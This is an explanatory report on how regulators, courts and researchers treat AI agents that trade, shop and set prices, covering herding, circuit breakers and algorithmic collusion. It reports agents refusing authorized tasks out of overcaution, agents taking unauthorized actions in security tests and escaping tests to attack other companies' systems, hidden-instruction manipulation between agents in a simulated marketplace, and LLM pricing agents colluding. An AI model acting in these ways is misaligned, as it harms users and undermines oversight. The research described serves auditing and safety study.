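In a May speech, *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, Atkins had already called it a mistake to treat AI as a break with history that needs an entirely new regulatory regime. He placed it in a line of tools that includes the telegraph, the ticker tape and electronic order books. He acknowledged that opaque models make it harder to tell how decisions are reached, and that errors could spread fast if many firms use the same tools. But he argued that existing principles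 still apply, and that firms remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools they deploy and for telling investors how they use them. He said the SEC would not dictate which models firms use, because such rules would soon be out of date.

He left room for new rules. His example was electronic trading in the 1990s, when the SEC gave new trading systems case-by-case permission for several years and then wrote a regulation to fit them. He warned that regulators who reject new technology push it offshore, where it can still hurt Americans. He cited FTX, the offshore cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022. FTX shows that Americans can lose money on a foreign platform, but it is weak evidence about AI agents, because people running the exchange misused customers' money.

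Atkins's principle works well when a broker builds an agent and offers it to customers. But elmerdata.ai points out that it doesn't settle the chip-stock case, because the broker supplied the account, another company supplied the agent and the customer connected them. Any of the three could have "deployed" it. Later, in September, Robinhood announced agents that customers can launch inside its own app. These look much more like a tool of the firm, yet Finder reports that the same disclaimer covers them.

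The letter also urged the SEC to revisit a July 2023 proposal on predictive data analytics. The rule would have required brokers and advisers to identify conflicts of interest in the technology they use with investors, and to eliminate or neutralize any that put the firm's interests ahead of investors'. A typical target would have been an app that nudged customers to trade often because the broker earns more when they do. The SEC, under Atkins, withdrew the proposal in June 2025 along with 13 others, and said it would issue a new one if it decided to act. The rule would probably not have covered an outside agent that the customer chose, since it applied to technology the firm itself used.

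There is still little other guidance. In October 2026 the SEC's investment management director told advisers not to wait for AI guidance, according to The Professions Cloud's *The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance* (2026). Hong Kong's securities regulator, however, plans to issue principles for AI agents under which people remain accountable throughout, Srinivasan (2026) reports in *SFC to issue new guidance for agentic AI on rising tech adoption*.

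### Whose side the agent is on

An agent can follow every instruction and still cost its user money. If a user asks for a good hotel in Boston, the agent might book one at $260 a night that pays its maker a commission, and never mention a better one at $210. The user gets a pleasant room, so has no reason to suspect anything. The loyalty argument is that people should not delegate purchases to an agent whose maker profits from steering their choices, unless the law requires the maker to put the user first.

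Genasci Smith and colleagues use Amazon as their example. Its "Buy for Me" feature, introduced in April 2025, buys products from other companies' websites while the shopper stays in Amazon's app. Amazon gains from keeping shoppers there and from the data on each purchase. It does not tell shoppers how its agent weighs Amazon's own products or advertisers against the alternatives. This is evidence that Amazon has a motive to steer shoppers and is secretive about how its agent chooses, but not that it steers them.

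They argue that disclosure alone wouldn't help much because users rarely see the options the agent rejected. They want Congress to impose a fiduciary duty on those who build and operate consumer agents, starting with finance and health care. This would legally require them to act loyally and carefully in the user's interest. Companies would have to disclose commissions, avoid steering that harms the user, and get consent before taking some high-stakes actions or using the user's data for anything but the task. Genasci Smith and colleagues reject requiring approval for every step because they think it would defeat the purpose of having an agent. They also doubt that lawsuits would be enough, and want regulators involved too, because a $50 overcharge that nobody notices is unlikely to reach a court.

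### A bill that restricts agents and opens doors for them

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act (S. 5051) would write much of this into law. He released a draft in June 2026 and introduced the bill on July 21. The details below come mostly from the draft, *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), and the introduced version may differ in places.

Companies that provide agents would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) before their agents could use the access the bill guarantees. Even people who run an agent only for themselves would count as providers. The agents could not benefit themselves at the user's expense, cause foreseeable harm, or act against the user's directions or reasonable expectations. They would have to act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person, keep real-time records the user can inspect, and not use the user's data for advertising. They would need the user's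 express permission to pass their authority to another company's agent. No contract could waive these duties, so a disclaimer like those in Greenwood's survey would not remove them. The FTC could revoke the registration of companies that broke the rules and count each affected user as a separate violation when setting fines.

The same bill would require platforms with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers to let registered agents act on the same terms as the user, through an interface with fair and nondiscriminatory conditions. A platform could charge reasonable fees for heavy use. It could also refuse agents that are unregistered, repeatedly involved in fraud or unable to meet its security standards, but it would have to report security refusals to the FTC, and the agent's provider could appeal. The bill would make Amazon's decision to block Meta's Muse much harder to defend.

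Warner presents the bill's two halves as complementary. The Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *A Framework for America's AI Future* argues that under the bill, startups could compete with the biggest technology companies and users could trust the agents acting for them. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, compares the access rules to the decisions that let Americans attach their own phones to the telephone network and keep their numbers when they changed carriers. Both decisions increased competition and use. If the bill works as intended, people will delegate more purchases because agents will be more trustworthy and able to shop in more places. People who mainly fear disloyal agents should welcome that, but those who want software to make fewer decisions have reason to oppose half the bill.

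The draft would do little for the chip-stock customer. It covers agents that deal with platforms above the 50 million threshold, and Robinhood has 27.7 million customers, so an agent that traded only there would not be covered. Even on a larger platform, the draft holds the provider responsible for a "pattern or practice" of violations, and a single misread instruction isn't one. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the bill doesn't address how users, sellers, platforms and providers should share the losses when an agent acts without authorization. The bill therefore addresses the loyalty argument far better than the accountability argument.

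The bill is unlikely to pass. The U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) lists Warner as its only sponsor and was referred to the Commerce Committee. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

### Testing for loyalty

Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, supports the bill's aims but doubts that anyone can yet check compliance. A log can record what an agent bought, but the agent's own explanation of why it did so is not reliable evidence. When several agents interact, investigators may be unable to trace a bad result to one of them. Users' wishes are also hard to determine, since people care about price, quality, ethics and status all at once. If the agent books the $260 hotel, its maker can reply that the agent inferred that the customer preferred a nicer hotel. Goodman does not think these problems defeat the bill, because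 governments can push the development of auditing methods, but until those methods exist, a duty that nobody can verify gives users little protection.

The objection is strongest for a single purchase. Over thousands of purchases, researchers can vary one thing at a time and see what changes the agent's choice, without knowing its reasoning. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) did this in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* by having agents from several AI companies shop in a mock online store and randomly varying each product's position on the page, price, rating and labels. The agents generally preferred lower prices and better ratings, as a person would. But a product's position also affected their choices, and different models favored different positions. The agents tended to avoid products marked as sponsored and to favor those with a platform's endorsement. Sellers could gain sales by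 rewording product descriptions to suit the agents. An auditor could use the same method to test whether Amazon's agent favors Amazon's products.

In *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), Microsoft researchers simulated a market in which agents for 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 businesses. The best models came close to the best possible outcome for customers when the search tool gave them ideal results. With more realistic searches they did worse, and they tended to accept the first reasonable offer. Answering quickly gave a business an advantage 10 to 30 times as large as offering better quality. Some businesses' agents also tried manipulation, including hidden instructions to the customer's agent. How well customers were protected depended heavily on which model their agent used. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attempt, while GPT-4o sent all its payments to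 the manipulators under the strongest attacks.

Greenwood instead tested whether an agent would respect a written contract that set out its duties to the user. An AI judge decided that the agent, based on GPT-4o mini, had met the standard in 33 of 40 consumer scenarios and all seven business scenarios. The agent typically failed by being too cautious and refusing tasks that the user had authorized. The results are encouraging, but they are weak evidence that an agent would stay loyal under a conflict of interest, because only three of the 47 scenarios included one that the test could score.

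Newer models have since replaced those used in all these experiments, so the failure rates are probably out of date. Newer agents can still exceed their instructions. According to Genasci Smith and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute disclosed in August 2026 that agents had taken unauthorized actions in 19 of 122 test cases, though these were security tests, not shopping tasks. The shopping experiments also mostly measured mistakes, such as accepting the first offer, rather than deliberate favoritism by an agent's maker. Outsiders can now measure favoritism, but no law requires companies to let them do so.

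### What courts and payment rules do with a machine's mistake

Courts have readily held businesses responsible when their own machines mislead customers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying his ticket. Air Canada's policy didn't allow this, and the airline refused to refund the difference. It argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told him. The tribunal in British Columbia took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but it fits Atkins's principle that firms are responsible for the tools they deploy.

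The principle is less favorable to consumers when the machine is their own. Singapore's highest court dealt with trading software in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020). After a fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange, a program belonging to the trading firm B2C2 sold ether at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades, and the court held that it had no right to. Because the software followed fixed rules, the judges looked at what its programmer knew and intended. They found that he had not set out to exploit a mistake, so the trades stood. This reasoning is harder to apply to an agent built on a language model, whose programmers don't choose its responses in advance.

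American contract law also tends to hold people to what their software agrees to. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every state except New York has adopted, two programs can form a contract even if no person reviews it. The act lets a person who makes a mistake on a seller's automated system, such as typing 10 instead of 1, cancel the purchase if the system provided no way to correct it. This rule doesn't clearly cover a mistake by the buyer's own agent, such as ordering ten pairs of sneakers instead of one.

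Payment rules have the same gap. If a thief uses a stolen credit card, federal law limits the owner's loss to $50 because the use was unauthorized. A shopper who gives an agent a card has authorized it to buy things, so a bank can argue that even a bad purchase was authorized. Card rules also allow disputes over goods that never arrive or don't match the order, but neither applies when an agent orders the wrong $300 sneakers and the store delivers them, so the shopper's best option is the store's return policy.

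## Do automated traders make financial markets less stable?

An agent that misreads an instruction costs its own customer money, but if thousands of agents sell the same stock at once, its price can fall far enough to hurt investors who have never used an agent. Economists call it herding when traders act alike, whether they copy one another or react to the same signal. Critics of agentic trading fear that agents built on the same few models will herd more than people do.

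### How a little agreement adds up

Suppose 10,000 agents each trade about $1,000 of one company's shares, and each is as likely to buy as to sell. Most of the orders cancel out. If the agents decide independently, the imbalance between buying and selling will typically be about $1,000 times the square root of 10,000, or $100,000. If their decisions are correlated, fewer orders cancel. For N agents with a typical order size of s and a correlation of r between any two orders, the typical imbalance is

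$$\text{imbalance} = s\sqrt{N + N(N-1)r}$$

An r of 0 means the orders are unrelated, and an r of 1 means they are identical. With 10,000 agents and an r of 0.1, the imbalance is about 3,160s, or $3.16 million, almost 32 times as large as with independent agents. Even an r of 0.01 would make it ten times as large. With an r of 0.1, the imbalance also grows almost in proportion to the number of agents. A hundredfold increase in agents makes it nearly a hundred times as large, compared with ten times if the agents are independent.

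How much an imbalance matters depends on the market. An imbalance of $3 million is trivial for Apple, whose shares trade for billions of dollars a day, but it could move a small company's share price a lot. If Robinhood's 200,000 agent accounts each traded $1,000 of the same stock with an r of 0.1, the imbalance would be about $63 million, compared with the several hundred billion dollars of US shares that change hands daily. Customers' agents are still too few to destabilize the whole market. Banks and funds could do more damage if they gave agents much larger sums. The formula also doesn't account for whether the agents are right. If they all buy an underpriced stock, its price reaches the correct level sooner.

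### What language models do in simulated markets

Agents might act alike because their models learned from overlapping text, or because they read the same news. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) asked seven language models how they would trade in 64 scenarios, which varied the gap between a stock's price and its fair value, recent trends, volatility and analysts' views. Trading to close the gap is useful, so the researchers set that part of each answer aside and compared the rest. The more capable the two models in a pair were, the more closely the rest of their answers matched. Models from the same company did not match significantly more or less than models from different companies, so investors might gain little from spreading their money across rival models.

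Their results imply an r of roughly 0.5 for this part of the models' behavior, far above the 0.1 in the example. But they averaged each model's answers over five attempts, which reduces random variation, so single orders would probably agree less. Seven models is also a small sample.

The same researchers then had language models trade in a simulated market for one stock, alongside traders who bought and sold at random. The stock's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later dropped to 90. The larger the models' share of the trading, the more closely the price followed the true value. Next, the researchers gave every agent eight comments each round, all claiming that the stock's stated fair value was 25 to 30 percent too high. When only language models traded, the price strayed five to seven times as far from the true value as in the baseline. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction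 only 42 percent of the time, whereas every order it placed had been in the right direction when the commentary was mixed.

This test was harsher than a real market, where some investors would doubt the story and profit by betting against it. Still, the agents failed because they all relied on the same false information, and a more capable model won't necessarily be more likely to reject it.

Other experiments are more reassuring. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that language models priced an asset near its fundamental value and rarely produced bubbles, though their strategies varied less than people's. Lee (2026) closely copied a 2009 trading experiment, replacing the human participants with 32 simulated agents based on four models. The agents mostly trusted their own information over the market's direction, but herded when told to maximize profit in a situation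 where herding paid.

Instructions therefore matter as well as models. Lopez Lira also found in *Can Large Language Models Trade?* that agents follow their instructions closely. So r should be lower if every customer writes a different strategy, and higher if thousands copy a popular one from the internet. Even sensible instructions can cause collective failures. In *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026), agents repeatedly caused such failures by each trying to protect themselves, much as worried depositors cause a bank run. Binding commitments helped only if enough agents made them early.

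### Three failures of automated trading

Simulations can't show how real markets would respond. The closest precedent is conventional automated trading, which has met resistance for four decades. In the 1980s the dispute was about program trading, in which computers send orders for whole baskets of stocks, and a related strategy called portfolio insurance. An insured fund tried to cap its losses by selling stock index futures, contracts that track the market, as prices fell. This works for one fund, but if many do it, each fund's selling pushes prices down and triggers the next fund's selling. John Phelan, chairman of the New York Stock Exchange, warned before the 1987 crash that such selling could end in a "meltdown".

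On October 19, 1987, the Dow Jones index fell 22.6 percent, still its largest one-day percentage fall, though the wider economy kept growing. A presidential task force led by Nicholas Brady found that portfolio insurers had sold about $4 billion of futures that day. Phelan had described the mechanism correctly, but it probably wasn't the whole cause. The economist Richard Roll pointed out in *The International Crash of October 1987* (1988) that stock markets fell in all 23 countries he studied, including many with no program trading. The insurers' trading was also only partly automated, because a formula determined the orders but brokers carried them out by hand in a Chicago futures pit.

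By 2009 the worry was high-frequency trading, in which software buys and sells within fractions of a second. Paul Wilmott, a financial mathematician, warned in *The New York Times* that July that algorithms following similar strategies could reinforce one another's trades, as portfolio insurance had. On May 6, 2010, US stock indexes that were already down about 4 percent fell another 5 to 6 percent within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. Shares in some large companies briefly sold for a penny.

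The official investigation traced the fall to a fund's program for selling $4.1 billion of futures. The program aimed to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. As prices fell, high-frequency traders rapidly passed the contracts back and forth, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. In *The Flash Crash* (2017), Kirilenko, Kyle, Samadi and Tuzun studied the records of every futures trade that day and found that high-frequency traders did not change their behavior as prices fell. These firms had not started the crash, but they normally held only small positions for short periods, so they could not absorb such a large sale. Wilmott was right about the feedback, although a simple selling rule started it.

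Critics had complained that software could send orders to exchanges with too few checks, and Knight Capital, a large US broker, proved them right on August 1, 2012. It had installed new trading software on seven of its eight servers but missed the eighth, where an obsolete program started running again. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight's system made about 4 million trades in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. Investors rescued Knight within days. The failure did not involve herding and barely affected the market as a whole, but it is the case most similar to an AI agent exceeding its instructions while staff struggle to find out what is wrong.

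### Pausing the market

A circuit breaker halts trading automatically when prices move too far. US exchanges adopted market-wide breakers in 1988 in response to the 1987 crash. After 2010 regulators added limits for individual stocks and revised the market-wide rule. It now pauses trading when the S&P 500 falls 7 percent, pauses it again at 13 percent and closes the market at 20 percent.

The best evidence for pauses comes from the flash crash. An automatic safeguard at the futures exchange stopped trading for five seconds at 2:45 that afternoon. Prices stopped falling and began to recover once trading resumed. The market-wide breaker had its main test in March 2020, when it halted trading on four days as the pandemic spread. A working group of exchanges and other market participants later concluded that it had worked as intended. However, the group was partly judging its own members' rule,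 and nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without the halts. On August 24, 2015, the limits for individual securities stopped trading nearly 1,300 times, which made it harder to price funds whose holdings had stopped trading.

China's circuit breaker made the sell-off worse. From January 4, 2016, trading paused for 15 minutes if the CSI 300 index fell 5 percent and stopped for the day if it fell 7 percent. Both halts occurred on the first day. On January 7 the market fell 5 percent within about a quarter of an hour of opening, and after the pause it took only about a minute to reach 7 percent. Regulators suspended the rule that evening. Because the thresholds were so close, anyone still holding shares after the first pause had a strong reason to sell before trading stopped for the day. Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing modeled this "magnet effect" in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*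 (2024) and found that a breaker can raise volatility as prices approach the threshold.

Chinese shares kept falling later that month, so the circuit breaker didn't cause the whole decline. Individual investors did most of the trading in China, which shows that investors can herd without AI agents. The US thresholds are further apart than China's, which gives sellers less reason to hurry. A badly placed limit on agents could have the same effect as China's breaker. If everyone knew that regulators would switch off all trading agents after a 5 percent fall, agents might sell at 4 percent.

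### Controls on the firms that trade

Other limits work inside each trading firm. The US market access rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010, requires brokers to automatically block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, or that look like errors, before they reach an exchange. The rule addressed the right danger and already applied to Knight when the firm failed, but Knight hadn't complied and no one had made it do so in time. In 2013 the SEC fined the firm $12 million for inadequate controls, in the agency's first case under the rule.

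The EU went further with its MiFID II law, which took effect in January 2018. Firms must test their trading algorithms, set limits on orders, monitor trading as it happens and have a kill function that cancels all outstanding orders at once. Exchanges must have circuit breakers. The effects of these controls are hard to measure because the EU changed many other market rules on the same day.

Such controls only partly contained a trader's mistake at Citigroup's London office in May 2022. Britain had kept similar rules after leaving the EU. The trader meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it and passed the rest to an algorithm, which sold gradually enough that the trader could cancel after $1.4 billion of sales. Several European stock indexes fell briefly, and regulators later fined the bank £61.6 million. A lower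 hard limit would have prevented the sale altogether.

A limit like that should work on AI agents too, if it operates outside the model. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, simulated a crash the size of the one in 2010. Adding 400 agents that sold when prices fell deepened the fall from 9.2 to 17.3 percent. Automatic halts and hard loss limits removed this extra fall when they operated without waiting for the language model. Wang and Saxena also reviewed papers on 15 academic designs for trading agents, and none described a halt of this kind.

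### Cheaper trading, and taxes on speed

Automation has also made trading cheaper for ordinary investors. In 2003 the New York Stock Exchange began publishing price quotes automatically, a few stocks at a time, instead of having clerks enter them. In *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (2011), Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld compared stocks before and after the switch. They found that algorithmic trading narrowed the spread, the gap between the best buying and selling prices, on large companies' shares. The effect on small companies' shares was unclear.

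Fast traders keep some of the benefit of automated trading. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill studied races on the London Stock Exchange in which firms compete to act on the same news, often within millionths of a second. Their paper, *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2022), estimates that ending these races would cut investors' cost of trading by 17 percent. This supports changing how exchanges work, for instance by matching orders in batches, which wouldn't require people to do the trading again.

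France, Italy and Canada tried charging for trades or messages instead.

| Country | Start | Charge |
|---|---|---|
| France | August 2012 | 0.2 percent on purchases of shares in large French companies, and 0.01 percent on orders that high-frequency traders cancel or change too often |
| Italy | March 2013 | About 0.1 percent on exchange purchases of larger Italian companies' shares, and 0.02 percent on excessive orders canceled or changed within half a second |
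| Canada | April 2012 | A fee on every message that a firm sends to the market, including cancellations |

Supporters of such taxes argue that they calm the market by driving out short-term speculators. In *Financial Transaction Taxes, Market Composition, and Liquidity* (2017), Colliard and Hoffmann found that France's tax reduced trading and liquidity (how easily investors can trade without moving the price) and did not improve the market by changing who traded. Capelle-Blancard and Havrylchyk (2016) found that it had no significant effect on volatility. The French charge on canceled orders applied only to firms operating in France and exempted market makers, so most high-frequency traders avoided it. In Italy, Cappelletti, Guazzarotti and Tommasino (2017) found wider spreads and higher volatility in the taxed shares.

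Canada's fee did affect the fast traders. Malinova, Park and Riordan found that messages fell by about 30 percent and spreads widened by about 9 percent, or about a cent on a ten-cent spread. Spreads widened because the firms that sent the most messages were also the ones offering to buy and sell at good prices. The taxes may be a reasonable way to raise revenue, but they did little to make markets more stable, and a fee on each order an AI agent places would probably not help much either. Caps and halts have a better record because they stop only the few trades that do damage.

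### What financial regulators think of AI agents

In October 2025, Jonathan Hall, an outside member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told Parliament that the Bank saw no current systemic risk from AI in financial markets (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). He named herding as a possible future risk. By November 2026, he was warning that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

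The Bank as a whole moved the same way. In April 2026 it rejected a parliamentary committee's criticism that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026). In June, after years of insisting that existing rules were enough (Seers (2026)), it acknowledged that they might have gaps. In *Agents of change*, its deputy governor, Breeden (2026), told central bankers that "our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". She thought it unrealistic for a person to oversee everything an agent does, and instead raised the idea of a market-wide kill switch that could limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown.

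Breeden also said that trading firms so far use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research, so regulators have few real trades to study. The Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank have joined a project with the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, to simulate a market with language models as portfolio managers (BIS's *Project Logos* (2026)). The BIS wants to compare these agents with rule-based ones and identify what makes them act alike. By October the Bank of England was considering a stress test of AI's effect on finance (Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026)).

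The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators from the largest economies, is more worried about cyberattacks than about herding by AI agents. In August its chair, Bailey, warned about frontier AI and about a disorderly fall in markets (Bailey 2026, *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*). He called AI's cyber risk the "most immediate concern" (Martin 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'*). Regulators of US brokers and Canadian banks also raised concerns about AI that month (Randall 2026, *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets*). In June the FSB had proposed 12 practices for financial firms that use AI, including agents, but it presented them as options from which firms can choose (FSB 2026).

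People and conventional funds can herd too. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) notes that many hedge funds follow similar strategies with borrowed money in government bond markets. Their selling appears to have helped push up French borrowing costs. The report also cites recent incidents that showed how hard it is to control AI agents, alone or in groups, but it describes the UK financial system as resilient. If agents replace funds that already act alike, r could rise or fall.

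US banking agencies have been slower to set expectations. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on how banks should manage model risk. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says the new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies planned to ask the public for information about banks' use of both. Better Markets (2026), which campaigns for stricter financial regulation, wants the agencies to reverse the exclusion, arguing that it leaves banks to govern their least understood systems themselves. It also warns that reliance on a few dominant models could produce herding.

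The exclusion has limited effect because the new guidance isn't enforceable even for the models it covers. Banks must also still manage the risks of agents under the general expectations that apply to everything they do, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell and American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* both point out. But the agencies have not told banks how to test an agent or when to shut one down.

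On September 24, 2026, attorneys general from 26 states and territories, including the District of Columbia, wrote to congressional leaders urging them to regulate AI quickly. They warned of threats to the financial system, critical infrastructure and national security, and called for AI development at a "safe, measured pace" (Tyson (2026), in *26 state attorneys general call on Congress to rein in AI*). Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, contrasted their request with the banking agencies' decision to leave agents out.

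The attorneys general based their case mainly on agents that escaped from tests and attacked other companies' computers, such as the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. Such an agent could plausibly attack a bank, but these incidents are not evidence that trading agents will herd. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026) lists the group's requests to Congress, including federal oversight of safety testing, public investigations of incidents, international cooperation to pace AI's development, and no national law that overrides state AI laws. None of the requests deals specifically with trading, where position caps and automatic halts have the best record.

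## Do pricing algorithms raise prices?

Algorithmic collusion occurs when pricing programs keep prices above the competitive level without an agreement between people. Legislators have also acted against surveillance pricing, the use of personal data to set an individual's price. Collusion raises prices for everyone, while surveillance pricing raises them for some people and may lower them for others.

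### Why a price cut can stop paying

Suppose two stores sell the same headphones at a high price and each earns $100 a day. If one store undercuts the other, it earns $150 that day. The other store then cuts its own price, and each earns $60 a day, the competitive level, for two days before prices recover. Over the three days, the store that cut its price first earns $270, compared with $300 if it had left its price alone.

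If the two managers agreed to keep prices high, they would be breaking antitrust law. A pricing program can reach the same result by trial and error. It tries a price cut, records a good day followed by two bad ones, and cuts prices less often from then on. If the rival's program learns the same thing, both prices stay high without the programs exchanging a message. Fast software makes this easier because a rival can retaliate sooner. If the other store could respond within an hour, undercutting would bring in only about $2 extra.

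### Programs that learn by trial and error

Most later work builds on an experiment by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. They had two programs set prices in a simulated market using Q-learning, a simple method in which a program keeps a table of scores. Each score rates one price in one situation, and the situation is the pair of prices from the previous round. With 15 possible prices there are 225 situations and 3,375 scores. After each round, the program updates the score of the price it has just charged:

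$$\text{new score} = (1-\alpha)\times\text{old score} + \alpha\,(\text{profit} + \delta\times\text{best score in the new situation})$$

Here α sets how quickly new results replace old ones, and δ is the weight on future profit. The last term accounts for retaliation. A price cut that starts a price war leads to a situation where every score is low, which lowers the score of the cut. The programs choose prices at random at first, then increasingly pick the price with the highest score.

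To measure collusion, Calvano and colleagues divided the profit above the competitive level by the gap between monopoly and competitive profit:

$$\Delta = \frac{\pi - \pi_N}{\pi_M - \pi_N}$$

In this formula, π is the actual profit, π_N the competitive profit, and π_M the profit if one monopolist set both prices. If the headphone stores each earned $94 a day, Δ would be (94 − 60) / (100 − 60), or 0.85, which was also the average Δ in the main experiment.

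To test whether the programs were colluding or were just bad at competing, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program cut its price in response, prices usually recovered within five to seven rounds, and more than 95 percent of the forced cuts lost money. When the researchers removed the programs' memory of past prices, the programs could no longer retaliate, and prices fell close to the competitive level. This is good evidence that the programs had learned to collude. Δ was 0.64 with three firms and 0.56 with four, whereas people in early laboratory experiments rarely managed to collude without talking when there were more than two sellers.

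The main objection is that this learning is too slow to matter. With typical settings the programs needed about 850,000 rounds, which would take eight years at one price change every five minutes. Firms could train their programs in simulations first, but Calvano and colleagues found that most of the coordination was specific to each pair. When they gave trained programs new opponents, Δ dropped to about 0.2, though it recovered in less than a tenth of the original time. Frick's *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) used a more advanced method that could reach collusion within 50,000 rounds, or about six months at the same pace. But the retaliation was strong enough to make a one-round price cut unprofitable in only 36 percent of the simulations.

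Programs can also overcharge by mistake. If two stores happen to raise prices in the same week, neither loses many customers, and a program that doesn't account for its rival's prices may underestimate how many shoppers a higher price would drive away. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) finds that faulty estimates of demand can keep prices high. Other programs provably settle on competitive prices, according to *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026). So the effect depends on which program a firm uses, and firms rarely disclose that.

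Trading programs can hold back similarly. An investor with private information profits most if rivals with the same information don't trade on it aggressively, because heavy trading moves the price and reveals the information. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated such investors with learning programs and found that the programs kept their profits above the competitive level. In some markets they did so by retaliating when the price suggested that a rival had traded too aggressively. In others, profits stayed high because the programs shared a learning flaw that made them give up aggressive trading after some bad luck and never try it again. Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion requires an agreement or intent. That is a fair objection to the word "collusion", but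 other investors still lose money.

### When a language model sets the price

Language models can set prices without a long training period. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) gave two GPT-4 agents the same kind of market for 300 rounds. Each agent saw recent prices and its own sales, and could leave notes for itself. The instructions were to maximize long-run profit and did not suggest colluding. Prices rose well above the competitive level, and profits came close to the monopoly level when the instructions repeated that profit was the goal. A reminder that lower prices sell more goods reduced Δ to about 0.55. In February 2026 the researchers repeated the profit-focused version with GPT-5.2 and found a Δ of 0.43, with prices about 22 percent above the competitive level.

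The evidence of retaliation is weaker for these agents than for Q-learning agents. In the runs with the highest prices, an agent typically followed its rival's ten-cent price cut with a cut of about one cent in the next round. The prospect of retaliation seems to explain part of the result. When the researchers replaced an agent's notes with a warning about price wars, the agent raised its price, but by only about 5 percent of the monopoly markup.

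Firms may struggle to prevent collusion by rewording their agents' instructions. Telling the agents to prefer early profit to late profit should have made undercutting more attractive, but prices barely changed, and the agents mentioned price wars more often in their notes. In 2024, ChatGPT would have answered no if a merchant had asked whether it would lead them into collusion. But an agent given the reminder about lower prices earned more than a rival without it. Merchants who noticed this would have a reason to write more aggressive instructions, which could bring prices down.

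All these markets are simple. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) notes that most studies involve two firms, although theory and laboratory experiments both suggest that collusion is harder with more. An online marketplace may have dozens of sellers, and nobody has shown that independent programs can collude in a market that size. But the agents in these experiments couldn't talk to each other, and talking would help real agents collude. Fish and colleagues report that when Andon Labs, the company behind the shop that Luna runs, gave agents ways to communicate, the agents used them to collude.

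### German gas stations

Many local gasoline markets have only two or three sellers. German stations must report their prices to a public database, and pricing software became widely available there in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used this data to see what happened next. They didn't know which stations had bought the software, so they looked for sudden changes in behavior, such as more price changes per day or faster responses to rivals. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of four such changes occurred within four weeks. About a fifth of stations met this test.

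Stations with good managers might both buy the software and earn more, so the researchers predicted each station's adoption from how many other stations of its brand had adopted. They estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15 percent (Clark and Ershov 2023). Stations with no local competitor gained nothing. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted, and then by almost 40 percent. If a station had earned 8 cents a liter before, an increase of that size would add about 3 cents a liter to the pump price.

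Neither software finding better prices nor researchers misidentifying the adopters easily explains the pattern, because a station without competitors should also benefit from finding better prices. Stations also became quicker to match a rival's price cut, though not a rival's increase. The evidence is still indirect, and Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence that any company behaved anticompetitively. No one outside the industry knows whether neighboring stations used the same software.

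### Software that recommends rents

In the American apartment market, the shared software is known. RealPage sells programs that recommend rents to competing landlords, and the Justice Department accused it of using their confidential data to make those recommendations. In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) collected data on software adoption and rents from 2005 to 2019. By 2019, about a quarter of the buildings in their data used such software.

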